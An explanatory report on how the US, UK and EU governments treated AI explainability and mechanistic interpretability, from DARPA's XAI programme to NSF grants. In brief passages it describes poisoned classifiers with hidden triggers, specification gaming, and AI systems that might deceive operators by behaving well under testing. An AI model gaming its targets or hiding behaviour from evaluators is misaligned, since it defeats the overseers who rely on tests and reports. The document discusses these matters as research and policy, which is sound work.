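# Interpretability as a priority in government AI policy, 2023–2025

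## What does it mean for a government to make interpretability a priority?

AI interpretability is research that makes the behaviour or internal workings of an AI system understandable to people. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. In October 2023, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for its AI Safety Summit, described this branch. In July 2025, the US government named interpretability a research priority in *America's AI Action Plan*. In June 2026, DARPA, the US defence department's agency for high-risk research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a programme, introduced in DARPA's *AI Forge* announcement (2026), that has interpretability as one of its three subjects.

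The move from a description to a programme took less than three years. But a government can describe a field, or even call it important, without spending anything on it. Two governments can also both endorse "interpretability" and mean different research, because the term is loose.

### Why developers cannot read their own models

A programmer writes every instruction in ordinary software and can trace a mistake to the line that caused it. Developers of a neural network instead choose its structure and a training procedure, which adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that set how strongly each part acts on the next) until its outputs fit the training data. The UK government's explanation in 2023 centred on this difference. It said that developers of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) specify only a learning process and get back hundreds of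 billions of numbers that do not map cleanly onto human concepts. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its Claude models learn during training "arrive inscrutable to us".

The developer can look up any of these numbers but doesn't know what they mean. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons, the smallest computing units in the network, respond to several kinds of input, and so do larger components. Early researchers had looked for a single meaning in each neuron, which would have made networks easier to interpret. Networks also reach right answers by routes that no person would take. The paper describes a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Where a person would add and carry, the network used a method based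 on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

### One false answer, explained in two ways

Explainable AI (XAI) is an earlier wave of research, prominent from about 2016, that aimed to give users reasons for individual AI decisions. According to Sharkey and colleagues, much of this older research focused on why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems. Mechanistic researchers consider a model understood when they can use what they know of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal.

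Suppose a user asks a chatbot to name a paper by a minor scientist, and it names one the scientist never wrote. An analyst using a typical XAI method would score each word of the question by how much it affected the answer. The surname would probably score high and the word "please" close to zero. These scores would be accurate but limited, because a correct answer might well have produced the same ones.

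A mechanistic researcher would look for what happened inside the model between the surname and the title. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined this kind of error by tracing the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines unfamiliar questions by default, but features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable) for known people and things can override that default, sometimes wrongly. On this account, the scientist's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the network held no facts about the papers.

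A researcher can test the second explanation by turning the feature up or down and checking whether the answer changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, ran tests of this sort on Gemma 2, a family of openly available models from Google. They found internal directions that track whether the model recognises an entity. By pushing the model's activity along those directions, they could make it refuse to answer questions about entities it recognised, or produce details about entities it did not.

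A mechanistic explanation is not better for everyone. Someone whose bank has refused a loan wants to know that their debts were too high for their income, and has no use for a diagram of the model's internal features. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about interpretability research, saying that a developer looking for a fault gets little from learning that layers 7 and 9 interact. The paper also points out that most interpretability methods are white-box methods, which need direct access to a model's parameters and internal activity, and that the companies behind the most powerful models often withhold this access. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, so an outsider can apply them to a closed commercial model.

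Policy documents tend to mention a handful of techniques by name:

- A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a picture or the words of a question, that most affect the output.
- A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information out of a network's internal activity.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses tangled internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list, in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

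Saliency maps belong to the XAI tradition, and sparse autoencoders to the mechanistic one. Probes are harder to classify because they long predate the term "mechanistic". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that researchers now often call them mechanistic anyway. Both probes and autoencoders can find mere correlations, so a causal claim still needs an intervention like the one on Gemma.

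### Four levels of recognition

A government can write warmly about interpretability without doing much to advance it. Four levels describe how far a government has gone, and each has a test that a reader can apply to a document or an agency.

| Level of recognition | Test |
|---|---|
| Mention | A government document names or describes the research, and no agency has to do anything as a result. |
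| Stated priority | The government, in its own name, calls for the research to happen. The case is stronger if it names a responsible agency. |
| Funded programme or staffed team | Researchers can apply for a stated sum, or the state employs people to do the work. |
| Legal requirement | A regulator or a court can act against someone who does not comply. |

The UK government only mentioned interpretability in its 2023 paper. It gave mechanistic interpretability a short paragraph and concluded in general terms that AI risk needed more research, without assigning any of it. The US government made interpretability a stated priority in its 2025 plan. It included interpretability in a heading and recommended that DARPA lead a programme, but did not specify any funding for it.

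AI Forge is harder to classify than the word "launched" suggests. On 1 June 2026 DARPA published *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information that gave universities until 22 June to describe their research capabilities. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a listing on a site that tracks government contracts, gives expected funding of $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year. On its first day the programme had an agency, a manager, a research agenda and an expected funding range, but no open call for proposals. On a strict reading of the test, it had not yet reached the funded level.

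The levels do not have to come in order, as the European Union shows. Its data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and entitles people to "meaningful" information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) describes lawyers' long dispute over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and the criticism that the wording is too vague to carry out. Even so, it is a legal duty, and it predates the British mention of mechanistic interpretability by five years. But the duty is to inform the person affected, and a company can try to meet it without anyone examining the inside of a neural network. A level therefore means little unless the kind of interpretability is specified.

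### How much a document commits anyone to

The type of document often settles the level of priority before one reads the passage on interpretability. A discussion paper commits its publisher to nothing. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper, states at the top that it does not represent the government's policy position, so citing it as British policy is wrong. A policy paper sets out the government's position, and critics can later hold ministers to it, but it may not assign a task to any particular body. A strategy divides up the work and names the agencies that should do it, but those agencies still have to find the money. A solicitation, an agency's formal call for funding proposals, is much better evidence of intent than any of these documents, because officials have had to decide what they want to buy. A request for information looks similar but is weaker evidence, since nobody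 wins a grant by answering one.

The American plan is a strategy, and the trade publication Breaking Defense pointed out that it is not an executive order and only recommends actions to the departments it names. The policy archive AGORA lists the plan as "enacted" by the federal government, but the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), puts the interpretability measures under the label "Recommended Policy Actions". A count of enacted documents in the archive would therefore group the plan with statutes.

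### The same words for different research

Policy writers often use "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" interchangeably. When officials do separate the terms, mechanistic work can become harder to find. The US standards agency, NIST, defined all three in its risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from that framework, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the output means to the user. Under these definitions, a researcher who traces features inside Claude is working on explainability, because that term covers underlying mechanisms, and a bank that tells an applicant why it refused them is providing interpretability. Technical researchers would mostly use these two terms in nearly the opposite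 way.

There was no agreed usage of "explainability" and "interpretability" for NIST to depart from. In *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) found that Amazon's definitions of the two terms nearly reverse NIST's, and that some researchers treat the terms as synonyms. They searched 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 words associated with trustworthy AI, found at least one in 322,209 papers, and then read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each word. Most of those that mentioned interpretability did so in connection with explainable AI (XAI). They warn that counting keywords can mislead, and the risk is greater with government documents, which rarely define "interpretability" at all. Nannini and colleagues reviewed British, American and EU policies on explainability and judged that they often rely on coarse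 notions of explanation. A literature review by CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Probasco and colleagues also work, found that researchers on recommendation systems do not clearly distinguish explainability from interpretability either, so officials cannot simply borrow the distinction from them.

Even the word "mechanistic" is ambiguous. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, who coined it around 2020 in work published by OpenAI researchers to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency methods. The paper identifies four meanings in current use. The strictest requires a claim about causal mechanisms inside the network. A looser one covers any research on a model's internals. Some people use the term for whatever a particular community of researchers produces, and others use it for all of AI interpretability.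 The definition at the start of this section is the strict one.

A better test than whether a passage uses the word "interpretability" is whether it concerns the inside of the model, meaning its parameters, its internal activity, or the mechanisms that cause an output. The British paper of 2023 passes because it distinguishes a model's inner functioning from its behaviour in response to individual inputs. The American programme passes only in part. DARPA's guide for university teams, the *AI Forge* report (2026), uses interpretability to cover the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems, which could include nearly everything. The first of its five interpretability challenges clearly passes the test. In it, DARPA objects that many current methods show only that "this feature mattered", and asks instead which internal mechanisms cause a decision. The second fails because it involves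 finding the causes of long-running failures without any access to model internals. The fifth is about how to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, and it is hard to see why that counts as interpretability.

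## How did governments take up explainable AI before 2023?

DARPA called for research on making AI systems understandable almost ten years before AI Forge. Its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme funded a dozen research teams between 2017 and 2021. The European Union had adopted the GDPR in April 2016, a few months before DARPA's call, and the White House included explainability in its first national plan for AI research that October. By May 2017, explainable AI had a funded programme in the United States and a law due to take effect in Europe, but mechanistic interpretability had not yet been named.

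In the United States, DARPA wanted explanations for soldiers and intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether to rely on a machine's advice. European legislators wanted them for citizens who were already subject to a machine's decision. A soldier mostly needs to predict what the system will do next, while a citizen needs grounds to object, so an explanation that helps one may be useless to the other.

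### DARPA's call for proposals

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016, with applications due by 1 November. DARPA attributed the difficulty of explaining AI systems partly to AI's success. Early systems could print a trace of their reasoning because they applied logical steps to symbols that a person could more or less read, but they were expensive to build and broke down in messy real conditions. Machine learning systems handled those conditions much better because they built their own internal representations of the world, but those representations left no readable trace.

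The call describes two people whose work this would make harder. One is an intelligence analyst whose software flags suspicious items in a mass of video, images and other data. Many are false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which items deserve more resources and which to report as evidence. The other is a test operator who has to decide how the armed forces should use a new autonomous vehicle, often in conditions its designers did not plan for. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's web page from that autumn, said that future "warfighters" would have to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage their machine partners.

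DARPA suggested three research strategies, and left applicants free to combine them or propose something else:

- Deep explanation meant modifying neural networks, or the way developers train them, so that they learned features a person could recognise or produced explanations along with their answers.
- Interpretable models meant using other kinds of machine learning that are easier to read, such as short lists of if-then rules.
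- Model induction meant treating any existing model as a black box, experimenting on it, and inferring a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way.

Of DARPA's approaches, only deep explanation involved looking inside a neural network, and even there it was optional. DARPA cited research that visualised the layers of an image-recognition network and research that attached concepts to its nodes, both similar to later mechanistic work. But it also suggested training a second network to write explanations without identifying the features the first had used. Under model induction, it was open to software that would "rationalize" plausible accounts of a system's reasoning, though a plausible account can be false.

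David Gunning and David Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the agency chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" for the programme's name because it wanted explanations that people could use and was interested in the psychology of explaining. Gunning managed the programme and Aha worked for the navy laboratory that evaluated it, so theirs is an insiders' account. They also report that merely summarising a system's inner workings had failed to satisfy users of the older, symbolic systems.

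### The teams and the money

Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation effective. Five of the eleven worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomous systems, and three on both. DARPA required each of the eleven to deliver a complete prototype, with a model and an interface that explained the model's output to a user.

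Some of this work examined the internals of models. Gunning and Aha describe software from a team led by Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, that probed a neural network to find out how it represented concepts a user had chosen. The software then ran experiments that systematically included or removed those concepts, built a causal model of their effect on the network's behaviour, and turned the result into a short narrative for the user. The experimental step has the same logic as the later experiments on Gemma, so XAI and mechanistic work were less distinct than their names suggest.

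DARPA's budget documents put the programme's cost at $11.1 million for the 2017 fiscal year. The following year's edition, DARPA (2019), listed $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request to Congress for $26.1 million for 2020. Those four figures total about $73 million, and the programme still had part of a fifth fiscal year to run. Individual contracts were large by university standards. Oregon State University reported $7.1 million over four years for a team of eight computer scientists, and Charles River Analytics valued its contract at close to $8 million. If the other nine contracts were similar, the eleven teams cost at least $80 million in total, which fits the budget figures reasonably well. Each team would then have received about $2 million a year, well within the range expected for a one-year AI Forge project.

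XAI was clearly a funded programme, with a manager, a deadline for proposals, signed contracts and a line in the defence budget. In the budget justification, DARPA said that developers, users and senior leaders had to feel confident enough to deploy AI in sensitive missions. It complained that most machine learning systems offered no explanation, or one that was too detailed, pitched at the wrong level or meaningless to the user. It did not mention the danger that a model might pursue aims of its own, which later became a main reason for wanting to examine models' internals.

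### Testing explanations on people

Gunning and Aha concluded that no automatic score could measure the quality of an explanation, and that teams had to run psychological experiments on users. The Naval Research Laboratory, as the government's evaluator, designed a common experiment with four conditions. Some users did a task with the explainable system but saw no explanations. Others saw an explanation for every decision the system made. A third group saw partial explanations, so that the experimenters could learn which features mattered. A fourth group used the best available conventional system, which gave no explanations.

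The teams then tested the explanations on users. DARPA's initial framework covered how clear and useful people found the explanations, how well they understood the system, and how well they did the task. To test understanding, it asked whether users could predict what the system would do next or say how to intervene. It also assessed whether users trusted the system appropriately, since a soldier is in more danger believing a faulty system than ignoring it. Users' ability to find and correct the system's errors counted as extra credit. None of these measures directly checked whether an explanation accurately described the model. Users who could predict a system well had probably learned something real about it, but it was possible to find an explanation satisfying without learning anything from it.

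In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation from July 2021, Turek counted 12,700 participants across the programme's user studies. About 10,800 of them did the experiments unsupervised through services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. These services make it easy to recruit many participants, but they are poorly suited to finding intelligence analysts.

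Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions alone. The results on whether explanations improved users' work were more qualified. Turek reported that the task had to be hard enough for an explanation to help, and that the mental effort of interpreting one could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. This finding is the most encouraging for the military, because DARPA funded the work to get users who could catch the machine's mistakes. But it is hard to judge how strong the evidence for it is, since the presentation gives no effect sizes for any of these conclusions.

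In one project, researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that explained its diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing similar X-rays. Radiologists who used it were better at predicting the system's diagnosis than at identifying the condition themselves. This is good evidence that the explanations conveyed how the system behaved, but it doesn't show that patients benefited.

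A Berkeley explanation tool that checked whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture also made the classifier slightly more accurate. Accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.9% on a set of aircraft images and from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird images. DARPA had started from the assumption that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which Gunning and Aha illustrated with a graph they called notional.

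The project closest to today's safety research came from Carnegie Mellon University. An attacker can "poison" an image classifier by tampering with its training, so that it makes a chosen mistake whenever a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears in the picture. The Carnegie Mellon tool produced altered images that approximated the hidden trigger, and a person used them to test whether the classifier was poisoned. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors alone. This person inspects a model for hidden behaviour, a different role from those of the analyst and the operator in the 2016 call.

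The programme ended in 2021, and the teams' software went into a public toolkit. By then, Turek listed policymakers and regulators among the people who need explanations, because they have to establish that a system's decisions are defensible and comply with the rules. Lawyers in Europe had been arguing for five years over what those rules required.

### Europe's disputed right to an explanation

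Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine takes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way, such as the rejection of a job application that no person has read. There are exceptions, for instance where the person has consented, but in most of these they can still demand human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the result. Articles 13, 14 and 15 require organisations that make such decisions to disclose this and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71, part of the preamble, mentions an explanation of the particular decision, which it lists among the safeguards that people should have. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not create rights by themselves.

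Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman popularised the phrase "right to explanation" in a 2016 paper on the new regulation. The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles defended the idea better the following year. They argued that information is meaningful only if the person who receives it can understand it and use it to exercise their other rights. Our candidate can hardly contest a rejection without knowing what it was based on. Article 15 also allows people to ask for the information at any time, including after the decision, when there is something specific to explain.

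Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR gives people no right to an explanation of automated decisions. Article 22 lists the required safeguards and does not include an explanation. The European Parliament had wanted one there, but the negotiators moved it to the preamble, which is not binding. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company collects the data, before it has decided anything, so the company can only describe how its system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, which Wachter and her colleagues took to mean the same thing. On their reading, people have only a right to be informed about the system. Even that right is narrow, because a company may be able to avoid Article 22 by having an employee take a real part in each decision.

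The narrow reading fits the drafting history better, though a right to contest makes more sense under the broad one. Europe's data protection authorities took a middle position in guidelines finalised in 2018. They wanted companies to find simple ways to tell people the reasons or criteria behind a decision, but did not require a complex explanation of the algorithm. By the end of 2022, the EU's highest court had not settled the question, and the AI Act, which would later add its own duty to explain, was still a draft.

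The outcome mattered a great deal to job applicants but had little bearing on research on model internals. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, proposed that companies could tell people what would have changed the result, for example that a candidate with two more years of experience would have got an interview. A company can work this out by varying the inputs and checking the output, without examining the model's internals.

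### Plans and principles

The period's other documents are softer. The US government published two national research plans, an executive order and a set of principles from NIST. It also endorsed the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and received a report from a commission that Congress had created. The table sorts these documents, the GDPR and the DARPA call by the level of recognition explainable AI received in each.

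| Date | Document | What it asked for | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | GDPR | Information for people about certain automated decisions | Legal requirement |
| August 2016 | DARPA's XAI call | Prototypes that explain themselves to users | Funded programme |
| October 2016 | National AI R&D Strategic Plan | Research on systems that can explain their results | Stated priority |
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | Information that lets people understand and challenge outcomes | Mention |
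| June 2019 | Update of the National AI R&D Strategic Plan | Continued research on explainability | Stated priority |
| December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | Federal AI that experts and users can sufficiently understand | Duty on agencies, short of a legal requirement |
| March 2021 | Final report of the National Security Commission on AI | More federal research money for interpretability | Mention, as advice to government |
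| September 2021 | NIST's four principles of explainable AI | Shared criteria for a good explanation | Mention |

The 2016 plan only just counts as a stated priority. In it, the White House's science council described explainability as a key research challenge and gave the example of doctors, who need reasons to justify a diagnosis or a treatment. But the plan did not assign research agendas to particular agencies, which were to follow it as far as their missions and budgets allowed. The 2019 update kept this arrangement. DARPA's funding cannot have resulted from the plan, because the agency had published its call two months earlier and, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's toolkit, had formulated the programme in 2015.

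In the same spirit as the GDPR, the OECD's principles ask organisations that develop or use AI to give people plain information about the factors and logic behind an outcome, so that those it harms can challenge it. More than forty governments, including the United States, signed the principles in May 2019. The principles are not legally binding, and signing them did not oblige any government to fund research. They did spread the idea of explaining AI for citizens' benefit well beyond Europe, in language that later policy papers could borrow.

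Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in the federal government, instructed agencies to make sure that experts, users and others could sufficiently understand the operations and outcomes of their AI applications. The order falls between a mention of explainability and a legal requirement for it, because agencies had to comply but citizens could not enforce it in court. It exempted AI research and development, as well as defence and national security systems, so it did not cover the soldiers and analysts for whom DARPA was funding explainable AI.

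The National Security Commission on AI repeated the military argument and extended it to politics. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that advocates more interpretability research, quotes the commission's warning that AI systems that often fail or behave unpredictably will get no backing from leaders, from the people meant to operate them, from the public or from Congress, which controls the money. The commission recommended more federal research spending to make AI systems interpretable. It could only advise the government, so its recommendation doesn't count as a government priority, but the memo later cited the recommendation as a precedent in its call for the government to make interpretability a strategic priority.

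NIST's principles are the most useful of these documents on the question that DARPA had only partly answered. Under them, a system should give reasons for its output, the reasons should make sense to the person receiving them, and they should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also operate only within the limits of what it was designed for. The third condition rules out explanations that are plausible but wrong. NIST's researchers distinguished it from ordinary accuracy because a model can give the right answer and a false account of how it got there. They noted that people also often misreport the reasons for their own judgments. The principles were voluntary, however, and included no method for checking an explanation against the workings of a large neural network.

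The Pentagon's case for XAI changed little during these years. In May 2022, a year after DARPA's XAI programme ended, the Pentagon's testing office warned on a page titled *XAI* (DOT&E, 2022) that autonomous systems would be less effective as long as they could not explain themselves to users. DARPA had written nearly the same sentence in 2016. The testing office probably copied it, so the page is poor evidence that anyone there had looked at the programme's experimental results.

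## When did mechanistic interpretability first appear in state documents?

The UK government used the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in its October 2023 discussion paper. Eight months earlier, NSF had offered American universities money for much the same research without using the phrase, so the answer depends on whether one counts only documents that use it. A search for the phrase also misses the $9 million that NSF awarded Northeastern University in May 2024 to open large language models to academic study, because NSF used different terms.

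### Explainability for users and regulators

At the start of 2023, officials in both countries mostly wanted people to understand the AI systems that they use or that make decisions about them, as the drafters of the GDPR had. In January, NIST published its risk management framework, which listed "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The framework counts as a mention because it describes a quality that organisations should look for in their AI systems and doesn't call for research on how neural networks compute, although its definition of explainability sounds close to mechanistic work.

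The British government's AI white paper followed in March. It gave regulators five principles, one of them "appropriate transparency and explainability". Ministers left existing regulators to apply the principles in their own sectors and chose not to put them into law at first. The white paper again treated explainability as a quality that a system should have, and defined it as how far the people concerned could understand the system's decision-making. A financial regulator could apply that to a bank's lending software without anyone examining a neural network's internals.

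### NSF's call for safety research

NSF's call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) came out on 27 February 2023, between the NIST framework and the white paper, and bears much more directly on mechanistic interpretability than either. It offered $20 million over two years for research on making AI systems safe. NSF expected to make about nine awards a year, worth up to $1.5 million each. It ran the programme with two private donors, Open Philanthropy, which had funded work on the risks of advanced AI for years, and the Good Ventures foundation. The donors presumably supplied some of the $20 million, so the public contribution was probably smaller.

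NSF noted that developers usually check a system against a fixed set of test cases, which gives little assurance about conditions the tests leave out. Proving a system safe for every possible input may be impossible. NSF therefore wanted tests on realistic but pessimistic data, and better ways to detect when a deployed system starts to behave strangely. It added that safety may sometimes require methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models", to find unexpected behaviour that black-box testing would miss. It was also interested in improving systems by changing their internal logic directly.

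This is a fair description of mechanistic interpretability, and researchers in the field often use the same metaphor of reverse-engineering. The motive had also changed since DARPA's XAI programme, which DARPA had justified by users' need to trust machines appropriately. NSF's list of failures to prevent included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the worry that a model might pursue aims of its own.

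Still, NSF's rules suited other kinds of research better. Every applicant had to define safety for a complete system, explain how to establish that the system met that definition, and present a plan for validating the method. NSF would return an application without review if it lacked any of these parts. A team that wanted to find out how a small network does arithmetic, with no particular product in mind, would have struggled to meet these requirements.

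The first awards fit this reading. NSF had made them by December 2023, when *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reported on those involving a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The first round made 11 awards worth $10.9 million, and none of NSF's published project summaries mentions interpretability. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. A Harvard team planned to look for theoretical assurances that generative systems such as ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour, which is closer to interpretability in subject but uses a different method. The summaries are only a sentence or two long, so a project may have included some interpretability work that its summary omits. Applications for a second round closed in January 2024.

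NSF's programme counts as funded because researchers could apply for a stated sum and work on model internals was eligible. It is weaker evidence that NSF made this work a priority, since NSF wrote that such methods may be needed "in some instances" and would have met its own goals without funding any.

### The American research plan of May 2023

The White House's 2016 and 2019 national plans for AI research both made explainability a stated priority. The third plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, came out in May 2023 and covers interpretability as well as explainability. It is the main evidence that the US government prioritised interpretability before 2025.

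The most direct passage is in the chapter on ethics and law, where the council called technical work on "explainability and interpretability" important for designing AI that respects values such as privacy and fairness. It described explaining a deep learning model as a hard technical problem. It used interpretability to mean making sure that users "can make sense of system behavior in context", which is very different from tracing features inside a model such as Claude. The council regarded interpretability as partly a social problem. It pointed to research showing that people overestimate how well others understand them, and concluded that interpretability would require fundamental research into communications.

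Other passages come closer to mechanistic interpretability. The council wanted theoretical work on how generative AI functions, and techniques for explaining and interpreting the outputs of the large models behind chatbots. It also suggested that a better understanding of how deep networks build their internal representations could lead to new designs that reason about uncertainty more directly and need less training data. This suggestion concerns the inside of the model, but its aim was a better network, and the council offered it as an example of why theory matters without proposing a programme.

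In its chapter on safety, the council acknowledged existential risk from artificial general intelligence and also "specification gaming", in which a system meets the numerical target its developers set without doing the task they wanted done. Examining a model's internals is one obvious way to look for such behaviour, but the council wrote only that these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research. In discussing security, it assumed that interpretability trades off against accuracy, as DARPA had in 2016.

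In the same chapter, the council called for a national effort to spread the tools needed to analyse very large models, so that researchers outside the few organisations that can afford to build such models could study them. NSF funded something very similar a year later.

The plan made interpretability a stated priority in the same sense as its two predecessors did. The council wrote it to coordinate and focus federal research spending, and called for the research in the government's name. The council also asked for consistent definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability", so it evidently knew that people used the words loosely. The research it prioritised as interpretability was mostly about helping users understand a system.

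### The British discussion paper

The UK government published its paper on frontier AI in late October 2023, days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Eight outside experts reviewed it, including Yoshua Bengio, who later led the International AI Safety Report, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. The government said the paper did not represent its own policy or the reviewers' views.

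The government discussed interpretability while asking how anyone could tell whether a frontier model is safe. Researchers could inspect the model's inner functioning to see whether it would behave as intended, or they could give it inputs and watch what it did. The government thought both approaches had serious limitations, and it was harsh about the first. It called mechanistic interpretability a "nascent field" that had so far explained only "a small fraction of behaviours in toy models". It said that saliency maps had proved unreliable or misleading, and that other techniques, such as probes, gave developers an incomplete understanding.

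The footnotes cite five pieces of research to support the judgment on mechanistic work. One studies a network that learned to do clock arithmetic using Fourier transforms. Another, Anthropic's decomposition of a very small language model into features, had come out only a few weeks earlier, so the officials were following the field closely.

A third paper shows what counted as success in 2023: an unusually complete explanation of one narrow skill. The researchers studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, finishes a sentence in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. The researchers traced this skill to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a last group copies the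 remaining name into the answer.

The government's assessment was broadly right for its date, though "toy models" is a little unfair to this study. GPT-2 small was a real language model trained on ordinary web text, but it was more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, and the researchers had explained only one of the many things it could do.

The criticism of saliency maps had even better support. In one of the cited experiments, researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Several popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. The criticism was significant for a government document because saliency maps were a mature technique and among the best-known products of the explainable AI tradition. The government rejected them as misleading while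 also describing their most promising replacement as immature.

The paper explained that many had turned to behavioural tests because researchers could not yet interpret the models. But these tests cannot cover every vulnerability, and nobody knew how to extrapolate reliably from the vulnerabilities they did cover, so there was no adequate way to check a frontier model. The government also warned that people who suspect an AI system treated them differently because of their sex or race will find it hard to get an answer without some insight into the model's workings. The warning applied a concern of European data protection law to frontier models.

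Despite this detail, the paper counts only as a mention. Its assessment that successes were confined to toy models is also out of date. By 2025, Anthropic had traced internal steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial product. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, written after such results, interpretability still trailed AI capabilities, and companies themselves projected that it would take 5 to 10 years before they could reliably understand model internals.

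In the same week, the British government published a companion document, "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety", which catalogued practices for AI companies, including testing by outsiders. Such advice can encourage a technique without making research on it a state priority.

### A safety institute without the word

The British government launched UK AISI at the summit and set out its plans in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The technology secretary presented this policy paper to Parliament, so it carried more weight than the discussion paper. It does not contain the words "interpretability", "explainability" or "mechanistic".

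The government gave the institute three functions: testing advanced AI systems, doing foundational safety research, and sharing information. A box on research lists examples of possible projects. Interpretability is not among them, though it would have fitted easily. Some of the projects are tools for governance, such as techniques for finding bias in training data, and others would improve the science of testing. A last group, on new approaches to safer AI, includes the study of emergent capabilities and ways to reduce the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants.

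The UK government gave no reason for leaving interpretability off the list, but two are plausible. It wanted the institute to concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or would not do, and Anthropic and others were already working on mechanistic interpretability. The October verdict may also have persuaded officials that a new body should not start with a technique that had explained so little. Lack of money is a less likely reason, because the institute grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million, and the government promised to continue its annual funding for the rest of the decade as long as the need remained. The list also only gave examples, so it did not rule out work on interpretability.

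The government had just explained why behavioural tests were insufficient in its discussion paper, which the founding document cites, yet it made testing the institute's first function. It admitted that tests might not reveal the full limits of a system's capabilities, and said that the institute would not declare any system safe. It also wanted to measure how well systems could deceive human operators. Behavioural tests are least convincing for this ability, because a system that is good at deception might also behave well when it is being tested.

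### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The American government funded the study of model internals in 2024 through a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant, which the NSF put at $9 million. Northeastern University announced the funded project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, on 2 May in *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). The project is led by the computer scientist David Bau. Inference is the process by which a trained model turns an input into an output, and the project aims to let researchers watch and alter that process from the inside.

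Large language models often have more than 100 billion parameters, and few universities own enough computing power to run one. Renting access from a company doesn't help mechanistic researchers, who need to see a model's intermediate calculations, because commercial services are built to return text quickly and keep those calculations hidden. NSF said that academia then had no platform that revealed them.

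The award description, reproduced in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a page on a site that tracks federal grants, divides the project into three parts:

- A shared computing service runs the largest openly available models, and scientists anywhere in the country can connect to it remotely. Many of them can use the same computing capacity at once, which keeps the cost down.
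- An open-source software library lets scientists write code that inspects or modifies a model's computations. They can run the same code on the shared service or, with smaller models, on their own computers.
- A training programme offers online courses and workshops, developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

With these tools, a researcher at a small college could try something similar to the Gemma 2 experiment on a far larger model, and publish the code so that others could repeat the experiment. The hardware is part of DeltaAI, an NSF-supported AI computing cluster at the University of Illinois.

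The main limitation is that the service hosts only open models. In 2024 the most capable models belonged to companies that did not release their parameters, so only those companies could examine the models' internals. The service did allow academics to study the next tier of models much more closely.

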